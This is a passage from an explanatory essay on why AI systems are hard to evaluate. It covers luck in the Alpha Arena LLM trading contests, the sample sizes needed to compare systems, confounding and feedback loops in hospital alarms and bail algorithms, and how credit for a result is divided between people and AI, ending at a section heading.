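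An AI platform trial could add each major version of a model in the same way, without organising a new trial every time, but the outcomes would take just as long to arrive. If a new version came out every six months and the outcome took two years to measure, three newer versions would have joined before the first had complete results, so researchers could not use those results to decide which of the three to admit. *Evaluating Efficiency of Platform Trials Under Delayed Outcomes Using Treatment Throughput* (2026) points out that planners often assume outcomes are available immediately. When outcomes are late, patients keep enrolling during the wait, and a trial can become larger than necessary. Platform trials are therefore most promising for AI when the outcome takes weeks rather than years.

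Regulators have a related tool in pre-agreed change plans. In the US Food and Drug Administration's version, called a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make to a device's software, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This suits a company retraining its own scan reader on more data better than one building on GPT or Claude, because the latter cannot describe in advance what OpenAI or Anthropic will change. The tests must also finish before the update is released, which usually means relying on an early indicator.

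A regulator could go further and approve an update procedure, judging it by how past updates turned out. This fits how developers work, but the record would build up slowly. If updates came every six months and outcomes took two years to measure, a procedure that had run for five years would have complete results for about seven versions. Even if all seven had done well, the true rate of harmful updates could be as high as 35 percent, because a procedure with that rate would produce seven good updates in a row about 5 percent of the time. Past success would also be weak evidence about an update much larger than the earlier ones.

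Whichever design they use, hospitals could record the exact version of the model used in each patient's care. This would cost little, and without it nobody could connect a late death or a missed cancer to the version responsible. Hospitals would also need to be able to return to the previous version if results showed that an update had harmed patients two years earlier. They could do so only if somebody had kept that version, and on current schedules the developer would usually have withdrawn it by then.

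## Chance: how many results are needed to tell skill from luck

The third condition is that there are enough results to tell skill from luck. Even results that arrive quickly can be too few for this. In trading, for example, profits are easy to recognise and appear within days, but it can take years to establish that a trader has skill.

### Alpha Arena

In October 2025 the startup Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade with in a public contest called Alpha Arena. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the design. The models traded futures on six cryptocurrencies, betting that prices would rise or fall, and could borrow to make their bets larger. They received the same instructions and price data, but no news. Every two or three minutes each model decided what to buy, sell or hold, and no human intervened.

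The contest lasted 17 days. These final balances follow from the profits and losses in Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*.

| Model | Final balance | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,232 | +22% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,919 | −31% |
| Grok 4 | $5,469 | −45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,329 | −57% |
| GPT-5 | $3,733 | −63% |

Reports differ on how the losing models did. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, which uses figures from Nof1's founder, lists them at $4,126 to $5,799 and ranks Gemini above Grok.

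Nof1 then ran four more contests in late 2025, in which eight models traded US technology stocks for two weeks. Only 6 of the 32 results were profitable, and together the models lost about a third of their money, according to a Bloomberg article on ThinkAdvisor. The best result came from Grok 4.20, whose predecessor had lost 45 percent in the first season. Nof1 plans a second full season with longer runs and control groups but had not started it by late November 2026, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026).

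Qwen's first place and GPT-5's last place in the table may be due to luck. A week before the end, Qwen and DeepSeek had both doubled their money, but by the last day Qwen had lost more than three-quarters of that gain and DeepSeek nearly all of it. Nof1 had warned that early successes might be luck and that a single short run could not identify the best model.

### The Sharpe ratio

Investors often judge a trader's record by the Sharpe ratio, which compares the average return with how much the returns vary:

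Sharpe ratio = (average return − return on cash) / standard deviation of returns

The standard deviation measures how much returns typically differ from their average. A trader who beats cash by 10 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 10 points, has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1, which is very good if it lasts.

To check whether luck could explain the record, statisticians divide the average return above cash by its standard error, the typical size of the error that chance produces in an average. The result is called a t-statistic. The usual standard of evidence is a value of about 2, because a trader with no skill would land that far from zero, in either direction, only about 5 percent of the time. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the time observed, so:

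t ≈ annual Sharpe ratio × √(years observed)

A trader with a true ratio of 1 therefore needs about four years to reach 2. Even then, about half of such traders would fall short through bad luck, and a trader would need almost eight years to have an 80 percent chance of passing. Weaker skill takes far longer to establish. For a ratio of 0.5, reaching 99.9 percent confidence takes 43 years, according to *How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (2019).

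The first season of Alpha Arena lasted 17 days, which is about 0.047 of a year, and the square root of that is about 0.2. A trader with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 1 would therefore have an average t-statistic of only 0.2 over the season. To average 2, the trader would need an annual ratio above 9.

A longer contest would help, but not enough, because developers withdraw language models too soon. If Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came third, had traded for the full 14 months it was available with a true Sharpe ratio of 1, its expected t-statistic would have been only about 1.1.

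Adding traders isn't enough to tell skill from luck if they all trade in the same market on the same days. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,505 AI agents that traded their users' real money for 21 days. One bad day could hurt thousands of agents at once, so the researchers grouped the results by day when they calculated uncertainty, and 21 days is a small sample however many agents take part.

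### Picking the winner

A contest draws attention to the winner, who is likely to have been lucky. If six traders differ only by chance, the best of them will finish, on average, about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 32 independent results would average about 2.1 above, enough to pass the usual test for statistical significance if the other 31 were ignored.

*Zero alpha* (2025), a blog analysis of Alpha Arena, simulated traders who made random bets on the same coins with similar borrowing. About 10 percent of them did as well as the leading model had done a week before the end. Alpha Arena had six entrants, and if six independent random traders each have a 10 percent chance of doing that well, the chance that at least one will is 47 percent.

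Bailey and López de Prado proposed a correction for this in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2014). Analysts compare the winner's Sharpe ratio with the ratio that the best of several unskilled traders would reach on average, rather than with zero.

For example, the winner of a one-year contest among six traders might have an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5. Chance alone gives a one-year ratio a standard deviation of about 1, so the benchmark, the ratio expected from the best of six unskilled traders, is about 1.3. If the other five traders are ignored, the winner is 1.5 standard deviations above zero, and about 93 percent of unskilled traders would do worse. Measured from the benchmark, the winner is only 0.2 standard deviations ahead, and the corresponding figure is 58 percent. Analysts usually want at least 95 percent. The full formula also adjusts for returns that are lopsided or unusually prone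 to extremes.

The count has to include every strategy the developers tried, including unpublished ones. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) reports a case with 545 recorded trials and 139 days of test data. The benchmark was a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4 annually, and every strategy fell far short of it.

Few researchers make this correction. Zhang (2026), in *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, audited 91 papers on trading with language models. Only 7 of the 75 papers with a trading test adjusted their results for the number of attempts. The median test lasted 12 months, and among the 13 papers that gave a usable Sharpe ratio in the abstract or conclusion, the median was 2.0. A ratio of 2.0 over one year gives a t-statistic of 2. That would just reach statistical significance if researchers had chosen the strategy in advance, but not if they had picked the best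 of six they had tried. Zhang sells research tools for trading, but has published the data behind these counts.

Selection can also hide skill. Alexander Izydorczyk of the investment firm NX1 Capital, quoted in ThinkAdvisor, expects anyone who finds a profitable AI strategy to keep quiet about it. If so, public contests leave out the best systems, and poor results in those contests are weak evidence that no AI system can trade well.

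### Yes-or-no outcomes

Luck causes the same trouble when an outcome has only two values, such as whether a patient recovers or a piece of code works. Suppose researchers want to tell whether one system has a higher success rate than another. The number of cases they need for each system is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates. The 1.96 sets a 5 percent risk of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 sets an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size, which is called the study's power. For success rates of 90 and 92 percent, n is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0736) / 0.0004, or about 3,200 cases per system.

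| True success rates | Cases needed per system |
|---|---|
| 90% and 95% | 430 |
| 90% and 92% | 3,200 |
| 90% and 91% | 13,500 |
| 99% and 99.5% | 4,700 |
| 99.9% and 99.95% | 47,000 |

Halving the gap in performance between two systems roughly quadruples the number of cases needed to detect it. Comparing systems also takes more cases as they become more reliable. To detect that one system fails half as often as another, researchers need 430 cases per system if the worse one fails 10 percent of the time, but 47,000 if it fails 0.1 percent. Systems are even harder to compare on kinds of failure that have never happened.

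In the second Penda trial, the treatment failure rates with and without the AI assistant were both about 2 percent and differed by only 0.2 percentage points. By this formula, researchers would need about 80,000 patients in each group to detect a true difference of that size, roughly 16 times as many as the trial had.

Two systems may differ in skill even when the measured gap between them is small enough to be due to chance. In a summer 2026 forecasting tournament, professional forecasters beat a team of ten AI bots by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the two teams had been equally skilled, chance would have produced a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time. The bots may have caught up, or one side may have a modest lead that the tournament was too small to detect.

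### Replaying the past

One way to get more results is to test a system on old data. Traders call this a backtest, and it can cover decades of prices in an afternoon. But a language model's training data may include what happened in those decades. For example, a model tested on prices from March 2020 may have been trained on reports of that month's market crash.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured this kind of memory by asking OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. The rank correlation between its guesses and the real moves was 0.69, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero.

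Researchers can limit a test to dates after a model's training cutoff, but that leaves very little data. GPT-5.6 Luna's cutoff is February 2026, so a test that ended in November would cover about nine months. Researchers can also hide company names and dates, as *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) did for nine of its ten short test periods. This makes the past harder to recognise, though a model might still identify an unusual crash from the prices alone.

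Another option is to train a model only on text written before the test period. Only one paper in Zhang's audit did this. In 51 papers, the test period might have overlapped with the model's training data, and 50 of those papers did not use such a model, trade live, or test after the training cutoff.

Careless dating of news can also give a system information from the future. Wang tested a simple rule of buying a stock for a day after good earnings news and betting against it after bad news. When Wang matched headlines to prices by calendar date, the rule earned an average of 0.32 percent per trade. But 178 of the headlines came out after the market closed, so those trades relied on news that had not yet been published. When Wang used the actual publication times and traded from the next opening, the rule lost 0.07 percent per trade.

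Old data is more useful when developers control exactly what a system has learned from. If a hurricane model was trained only on storms up to 2022, developers can test it fairly on those of 2023, because its training data contains nothing about them. General-purpose language models learn from text that describes past events, so each new release with a later cutoff leaves fewer past events for a fair test.

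### Outcomes with a ceiling

More results don't help when the task leaves the better system little or no room to outperform the other. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, even if one is vastly more intelligent. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra scored 49 out of 50 on the physics calculations, so a slightly better model and an enormously better one could each beat it by only one point.

Because of luck, even a system that always makes the right choice can score well below 100%. Suppose that of every 100 patients with some disease, 88 recover and 10 die whatever the treatment, so only 2 depend on the right choice. With a system that always chose correctly, 90 patients would recover, compared with an average of 89.8 for a system that chose correctly nine times in ten. Researchers would need more than 350,000 patients per system to tell the two apart.

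Forecasting has a similar limit. For an event with a true probability of 70 percent, a forecaster who says 70 percent has an expected Brier score of 0.21, the best possible, and one who says 75 percent does only slightly worse, at 0.2125. If every question were like this one, telling the two forecasters apart would take about 2,600 independent questions, even if both answered all of them.

Usually nobody knows what the best possible score is. An event that looks 70 percent likely to one forecaster may look 95 percent likely to another who has noticed more, and who can therefore score far better than 0.21. When scores stop improving, the systems may have reached the limit of what anyone could predict, or they may all be missing the same thing.

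For some decisions, the ceiling doesn't matter much. A hospital that picked the wrong one of those two systems would lose one patient in 500, and only for this disease. But the ceiling matters more when people use the score to guess how a system will do on other tasks. On a harder task, the vastly better system might be much more useful, or much more dangerous, than its score on the easy task suggests.

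Evaluators can sometimes get around a ceiling by choosing harder cases or by making systems compete directly, as chess developers do with each new engine.

### Getting more from each result

The most reliable way to reduce the effect of luck is to run more independent trials, which hurricane forecasting supplies every season. In trading, Wang ran six models through three periods of the US stock market, 91 runs in all. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random starting number ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. In the 2026 period, the average returns of the best and worst models were only 8.7 points apart. Averaging several runs reduces the randomness in the model's answers, but this removes only some of the luck because every run still takes place in the same market.

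Wang got more evidence from the same runs by scoring each decision separately. The agents made 9,101 purchases and sales, and Wang compared each one with the same trade in a random stock from the same sector on the same day. Agents with no skill would have an average percentile rank of 50, and these averaged 54. Some runs did unusually well, but almost as many did unusually badly. This is fairly good evidence that the agents had little or no skill at picking stocks, which a year's total profit could not have shown. But the models were small or mid-size, so the result may not hold for the strongest ones.

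Paired comparisons also reduce the number of cases needed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing language models question by question when they have answered the same questions, because the difficulty of each question then cancels out. Suppose the two systems with success rates of 90 and 92 percent handle the same cases, and the better one alone succeeds in 3 percent of them and the worse one alone in 1 percent. Researchers then need about 780 shared cases instead of 3,200 separate ones for each system. Pairing works for reading scans or forecasting storms, where two systems can judge the same case, but not for choosing a patient's treatment, because researchers can't see how the same patient would have done on each treatment.

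Some measures depend less on luck than others. Wang instructed GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30 percent of its money in cash when markets were uncertain or falling. In all six paired runs, the model held less in stocks with this instruction than without it, by an average of 30 percentage points. If the instruction had made no difference, all six pairs would have moved in the same direction only about 3 percent of the time. Profit depends much more on luck. When Wang removed the news from the model's instructions in 18 paired runs, the effect on total return could have been anything from a loss of 3.4 points to a gain of 2.7.

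The steadier measures, such as how much cash a model holds, can expose a bad trader quickly, even though investors care about profit. Protos reports that Qwen, the winner of Alpha Arena's first season, paid $1,654 in fees. To cover them, its trades had to earn almost 17 percent of its starting money in 17 days. Qwen did that once, but few traders could keep it up for a year.

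## Confounding: what would have happened otherwise

Collecting more results reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't show that the system caused them. The fourth condition is that evaluators can trace results to the system. They have to establish that the system made a difference before they can divide the credit between it and the people who work with it.

Whether a system made a difference depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if nobody had used it or if it had acted differently. Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* that researchers see only the outcome of the care each patient received. Researchers therefore need a second group of patients to stand in for the counterfactual, and that group may differ in other ways. Confounding is a difference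 in outcomes that something other than the system caused.

Suppose a hospital sends most of its easy cases to an AI system and most of its hard ones to doctors.

| | Easy cases cured | Hard cases cured | All cases cured |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 810 of 900 (90%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 850 of 1,000 (85%) |
| Doctors | 95 of 100 (95%) | 450 of 900 (50%) | 545 of 1,000 (54.5%) |

The AI system has a much better overall record, although the doctors do better with both easy and hard cases. A million more cases assigned in the same way would only make the wrong answer look more certain. If the hospital records how hard each case is, researchers can compare cases of similar difficulty. But a nurse may have assigned patients by how ill they looked, which isn't in any record. The bias can also make an AI system look worse than it is, because people may turn to a very capable system only after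 everything else has failed.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A hospital alarm is meant to change what happens to the patient, whereas a hurricane forecast doesn't change the hurricane's course. Suppose an alarm flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would die without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and save 30 of the 40. The record then shows 100 warnings and 10 deaths, so the alarm seems to have been right 10 times in 100. If the doctors had ignored it, 40 patients would have died and the alarm would have looked four times as accurate.

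Retraining the alarm on this record can harm patients. In the new data, these patients have a 10 percent risk of death, so an updated alarm may stop flagging them. If it does, doctors stop treating them early, and the death rate returns to 40 percent. Lenert and colleagues warned in 2019 that prognostic models, which predict how a patient will fare, would be "victims of their own success" in this way.

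Perdomo and colleagues developed a general theory of such effects, called performative prediction, in 2020. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) summarises the theory as saying that when predictions inform decisions, they change the outcomes they are meant to predict. A prediction is performatively stable if it is accurate about the outcomes that follow when people act on it.

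A stable prediction is not always the most useful one. Suppose doctors treat patients more intensively when the predicted risk is higher, so that the actual death rate is 40 percent minus 0.6 times the predicted risk. A prediction of 25 percent is stable, because 40 − 0.6 × 25 = 25. A prediction of 40 percent would lead to more treatment, and only 16 percent of patients would die. That prediction is off by 24 percentage points, but nine fewer patients in every hundred would die than with the accurate one.

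*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that even a model that is calibrated on outcomes it has influenced can have the highest average error of all the models considered. For example, a forecast of 50 percent might make an event happen half the time, when a different forecast would have made it almost certain.

### Predictions that come true by causing harm

A prediction can also cause the bad outcome it predicts. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a cancer centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying patients because of the side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, then gives radiotherapy only to patients with the best predicted survival. But fast-growing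 tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws it from the patients it helps most.

Suppose there are 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 40 of the first group and 60 of the second survive for six months. After the change, only 20 of the first group survive, but still 60 of the second. A common test of such a model is the AUC, the chance that it rates a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. The AUC rises from 0.60 to about 0.71, so the model has improved by this test even though 20 more patients have died.

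Checking calibration would help here, because the model predicted 40 percent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours but only 20 percent survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has made no useful difference, because either treatment stayed the same or it changed only for patients whose outcomes the change could not affect. The proof covers a simple setting, in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one.

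However, hospitals often respond to poor calibration by retraining the model, which would remove the warning sign. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* illustrates the cycle with a patient whose lungs have failed after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital refuses ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood, to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 percent. The model predicts 9 percent, so the patient is refused ECMO and dies. When developers retrain the model on such cases, it predicts even lower survival for similar patients.

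Even without a feedback loop, the patients at greatest risk may not be the ones a treatment can help. In a study that Kosmidis and colleagues review, Marafino and colleagues examined 1.5 million American hospital stays to see who benefited from follow-up after discharge. They found that the estimated benefit did not correspond to the predicted risk of readmission. They projected that choosing patients by estimated benefit would prevent up to 4,458 readmissions a year, compared with about 1,246 under the hospitals' actual choices.

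### The bail study

In many decisions, people see the outcome of only the option they chose. A judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have come back to court. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) gives another example, doctors who withdraw life support from a comatose patient and never learn whether the patient would have recovered. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns from or that evaluators score it against.

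Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied this problem using the records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City from 2008 to 2013. Judges had released about 74 percent of them, and about 15 percent of those released missed a court date. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict missed court dates from the defendant's charge, criminal record and age. New York law required judges to consider only the risk of flight, so "crime" in the study's main results mostly means failure to appear in court.

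Judges had released nearly half of the 1 percent of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and 56 percent of those released missed a court date. Releasing so many of them looks like a serious mistake, but it doesn't show that the algorithm would choose better overall. The algorithm would also release some people whom judges had jailed, and nobody knows how those people would have behaved. The judges may have noticed something in the courtroom that was missing from the file.

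Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of this by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Cases were assigned more or less at random, so both kinds of judge saw similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90 and have the algorithm pick the ten it rates riskiest to jail. All 90 had been released, so the researchers know how each of the remaining 80 behaved. If 9 of them missed a court date, compared with 12 of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge.

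In the New York data, the algorithm chose which defendants to detain better than strict judges did. The additional defendants those judges jailed were not simply the riskiest ones, and the algorithm could have achieved the same reduction in missed court dates with about half as many extra detentions.

The best-known results come from a simulation in which the algorithm made every decision. It cut "crime" by up to 24.7 percent with the same number of people in jail, or cut detention by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in crime. Violent crime fell too, and the algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities. These estimates are less certain than the comparison between judges, because the researchers had to infer jailed defendants' outcomes from those of released defendants with similar records. They concluded that the gains would probably still be large after allowing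 for what judges might have seen, but no court had followed the algorithm.

### Advice that nobody follows

Comparing judges can test extra detentions, because lenient judges released those defendants, but it cannot test the release of someone whom every judge would jail. Many statistical corrections assume that each kind of case has some chance of having its outcome observed. *Learning under selective labels* argues that this assumption fails when experts consistently make the same choice. Researchers can fill in the missing outcomes by other methods, but *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that all of them depend on assumptions that nobody can verify.

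Real-world results can't show whether a superhuman adviser is better than experts if the experts follow only the advice they already agree with. Suppose a system recommends treatments for 1,000 patients. In 900 cases doctors would have chosen the same treatment anyway, and in the other 100 they think the advice is wrong and refuse it. The hospital's records would look the same whether the refused advice would have saved 20 more lives or killed 20 people. They show the results of the system's advice only in the 900 cases where it changed nothing.

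Evaluators can learn more if doctors differ in which advice they refuse, much as researchers learned from lenient judges. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who could overrule an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they overruled it, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. This is a good reason to take refused advice seriously, but the judges were choosing between two familiar options. If a system recommended a treatment that no doctor had ever tried, there would be no cases to compare.

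### Building a fair comparison

A randomised trial deals with confounding most directly, because random assignment balances the groups even on characteristics that nobody has recorded. It still depends on the groups not influencing each other. A doctor who sees the system's advice for one patient may apply what they learned to the next, even if that patient is in the comparison group. Researchers therefore often randomise clinicians, as in the Penda trials, or whole wards. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend this design for prediction models. But such trials need more patients, because patients on the same ward share staff and habits.

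Randomising access to a system measures only the effect of offering its advice. If doctors refuse its best advice, the trial will show little benefit. That result is correct for the system as those doctors use it, but testing the refused advice would require randomising the treatment itself.

In a staggered rollout, hospitals or wards get the system at different times, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial when the order is random. One such trial tested a sepsis alarm on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics can save the patient. The alarm used a simple score rather than AI. At first it ran on every ward with its alerts hidden from staff. Then, every two months, staff on five more wards began to see them.

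The Saudi trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021, so Covid-19 arrived partway through. A simple before-and-after comparison would have mixed the alarm's effect with the pandemic's, but the staggered design let researchers compare wards with and without the alarm during the same months. *Electronic Sepsis Screening and Mortality* reports that deaths in hospital within 90 days fell significantly, and also mentions possible contamination between wards and a rise in *C. difficile* infections. Because more wards have the system later in such a trial, the result also depends on estimating the underlying trend correctly. If managers choose the order instead of drawing lots, researchers must also assume that the hospitals that went first were not already improving faster.

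Researchers who can't control the rollout sometimes use target trial emulation. They write down the randomised trial they would have run, including who could join and when follow-up would start, and then apply those rules to existing records. This prevents some timing errors. Suppose one group contains patients whose doctors followed an AI system's advice within three hours, and the other contains everyone else. A patient who dies after one hour, before the doctor has acted, counts in the second group and makes the advice look better than it was. One solution is to start follow-up at three hours and include only patients who are still alive then.

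Even with careful timing, the method assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the doctor's decision and the patient's outcome. This will often be false, because doctors often follow or reject advice based on something they have just seen at the bedside.

### Hospital alarms with and without a control group

CHARTwatch, an AI warning system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, alerts staff when a patient on a general medical ward seems likely to get worse. Patient Safety Learning's *Clinical evaluation of a machine learning–based early warning system for patient deterioration* (2024) reports a 26 percent reduction in unanticipated deaths after the hospital introduced it. However, the hospital switched it on in late 2020, when the pandemic had changed both who came to hospital and how staff treated them, so the reduction may not be entirely due to CHARTwatch.

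The researchers also had a control group of patients on specialist wards without the alerts. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the control group from the change in the group with alerts. Suppose deaths fall from 30 to 22 per 1,000 patients on wards with alerts and from 30 to 26 on wards without them. Looking only at the wards with alerts, we might conclude that the alerts prevented 8 deaths per 1,000, but deaths would probably have fallen by 4 per 1,000 anyway. The method assumes that, without the alerts, deaths would have followed the same trend on both groups of wards.

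Kosmidis and colleagues report that the controlled estimate for CHARTwatch was too imprecise to confirm the reduction, even with 13,649 admissions to general medicine and 8,470 to the comparison wards. The alarm may well have saved lives, but the 26 percent figure is much weaker evidence of that than it seems.

The table compares this evidence with results for three other warning systems that use machine learning.

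| System | Comparison | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| CHARTwatch | Same wards before and after | 26% lower (unanticipated deaths) |
| CHARTwatch | Change compared with other wards | Too imprecise to tell |
| TREWS (sepsis) | Alerts confirmed within three hours or not | 18.7% lower |
| Advance Alert Monitor | Hospitals with the system or still waiting, not randomised | 16% lower |
| Alarm based on nurses' records | 74 hospital units, randomised | 42% lower |

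The TREWS result comes from five American hospitals in the Johns Hopkins system. All 6,877 patients in the analysis had the alarm, and the researchers compared those whose clinicians confirmed the alert promptly with those whose clinicians did not. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower with prompt confirmation (confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), according to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*. Scientific American reported that the findings suggested TREWS had reduced mortality, but the analysis included no patients without the alarm. Clinicians may also have responded faster on quieter shifts, or to patients with more obvious and treatable infections. The researchers adjusted for recorded differences but did not assign the quick responses at random.

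The evidence for Advance Alert Monitor is stronger. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) describes its staggered introduction at 19 American hospitals. Researchers compared patients who reached the alert threshold where the system was running with similar patients where it was not yet running. The second group provides an estimate of how many flagged patients would have died without a warning. The adjusted risk of death within 30 days was 16 percent lower where the system was running, with an interval from 10 to 22 percent. However, the order in which hospitals introduced the system was not random.

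The randomised result in the table is the best evidence that such an alarm can save lives. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55 percent of patients died in units with the alarm and 0.95 percent in units without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. But Kosmidis and colleagues report that making another AI sepsis alert visible had no material effect in a randomised staggered rollout at four American children's emergency departments.

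Averaging the published studies doesn't remove confounding, because most of them are not randomised. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care for the management of sepsis* combined 36 studies, only six of them randomised trials, and estimated that alerts reduced the risk of death by 29 percent. The analysis took its starting estimate from the other 30 studies and updated it with the trials, so any confounding in those 30 could carry over into the final figure.

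### Withholding a system that may be better

Randomising patients means withholding the system from some of them. Doctors usually consider this ethical when experts are uncertain which treatment is better, a condition known as clinical equipoise. This rule is hard to apply to a superhuman system, because experts may be too confident in the system to withhold it, even though the trial is needed to test whether their confidence is justified. Most doctors believed in the heart-rhythm drugs tested in CAST, but the drugs turned out to kill patients.

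A staggered rollout is easier to defend, since a large organisation can rarely install a system everywhere at once. If some hospitals have to wait anyway, choosing the order at random doesn't make any more of them wait. The University of Maryland, Baltimore's *UMMS Sepsis Early Prediction Score (SEPSys) and RESCUE Score Combined Clinical Trial* uses this design to test two warning scores. It began in February 2026, with 150,000 planned participants. Once every hospital has the system, researchers can compare it only with old records.

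Another option is to make the comparison group smaller. A trial with 5,000 patients in each group is about as precise as one with 25,000 patients using the system and 2,800 without it. The second trial withholds the system from 2,200 fewer people. But it needs almost three times as many participants, so it will usually take longer, and patients outside the trial may have to wait for the answer.

Researchers can sometimes avoid having to withhold anything at random. In another study that Kosmidis and colleagues review, Gallo and colleagues compared hospital patients just above the score that triggered an alert with patients just below it. A patient one point over the line is much like a patient one point under it, except for the alert. But the main analysis could use only 963 of the 9,938 patients, and it measured the benefit only for borderline cases. The sickest patients all got the alert,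 so there was nobody to compare them with.

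## Attribution: dividing a result between people and machines

A fair comparison can show that patients did better because their clinicians had an AI system, but not how much of the improvement the system would have produced without the clinicians. The second half of the fourth condition is therefore attribution, or deciding how much of a joint result is due to the system and how much to the people and tools working with it. Official hurricane forecasts already have this problem, because forecasters can see an AI model's predicted track before they issue their own.

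### Uplift and Shapley shares

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* recommends reporting what a person achieves alone, what the AI achieves alone and what the two achieve together. Uplift is the amount that one adds to what the other achieves alone. Suppose a programmer alone finishes 10 programs a month, an AI alone finishes 20, and together they finish 60. The AI's uplift to the programmer is 50, and the programmer's uplift to the AI is 40. These add up to 90, more than the 60 they produced, because both figures include the 30 programs that needed the two of them together.

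In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint result so that the shares add up to the total. It takes every order in which the members could have joined the team and averages what each one adds on arrival:

- If the programmer starts, the programmer adds 10 and the AI then adds 50.
- If the AI starts, the AI adds 20 and the programmer then adds 40.

The programmer's share is the average of 10 and 40, or 25. The AI's share is the average of 50 and 20, or 35.

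This is a reasonable way to split a bonus, but it doesn't predict what happens if the programmer leaves. Output would fall from 60 to 20, a loss of 40 programs rather than 25. Very different teams can also have identical shares:

| Programmer alone | AI alone | Together | Shares (programmer, AI) | Lost if the programmer leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 60 | 25, 35 | 40 |
| 25 | 35 | 60 | 25, 35 | 25 |
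| 50 | 60 | 60 | 25, 35 | 0 |

When the AI can finish all 60 programs alone, the programmer still gets credit for 25, because the programmer would have been useful without the AI. Someone who makes the result worse can also get credit. If the AI could finish 20 programs alone but the pair finished only 18, the programmer's share would still be 4. In a real case, something similar happened with most of the judges who overruled the bail algorithm.

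An employer deciding whether to keep the programmer should compare output with and without that person and ignore the shares. For smaller changes, such as cutting the time a doctor spends checking each AI diagnosis, the Stanford researchers suggest measuring how much the team's performance changes with each extra minute of human time.

### A trial with experienced programmers

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured uplift directly in a randomised trial in early 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who maintained large, established open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and help to improve) and had worked on them for five years on average.

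Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided by a simulated coin flip whether the developer could use AI on that task. The 246 tasks took about two hours each. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent longer. Experts were further off than the developers. On average, those in economics predicted a saving of 39 percent, and those in machine learning predicted 38 percent.

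Screen recordings showed that developers spent less of their time writing code and more prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its work. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues think the developers' deep knowledge of their projects also contributed to the slowdown, since it left the AI less to add, and they warn against assuming the same slowdown in new or unfamiliar projects. The trial is now mainly useful as evidence about people's judgment. Developers who had just done the work and recorded their own times were wrong about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down.

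### When people refuse to work without AI

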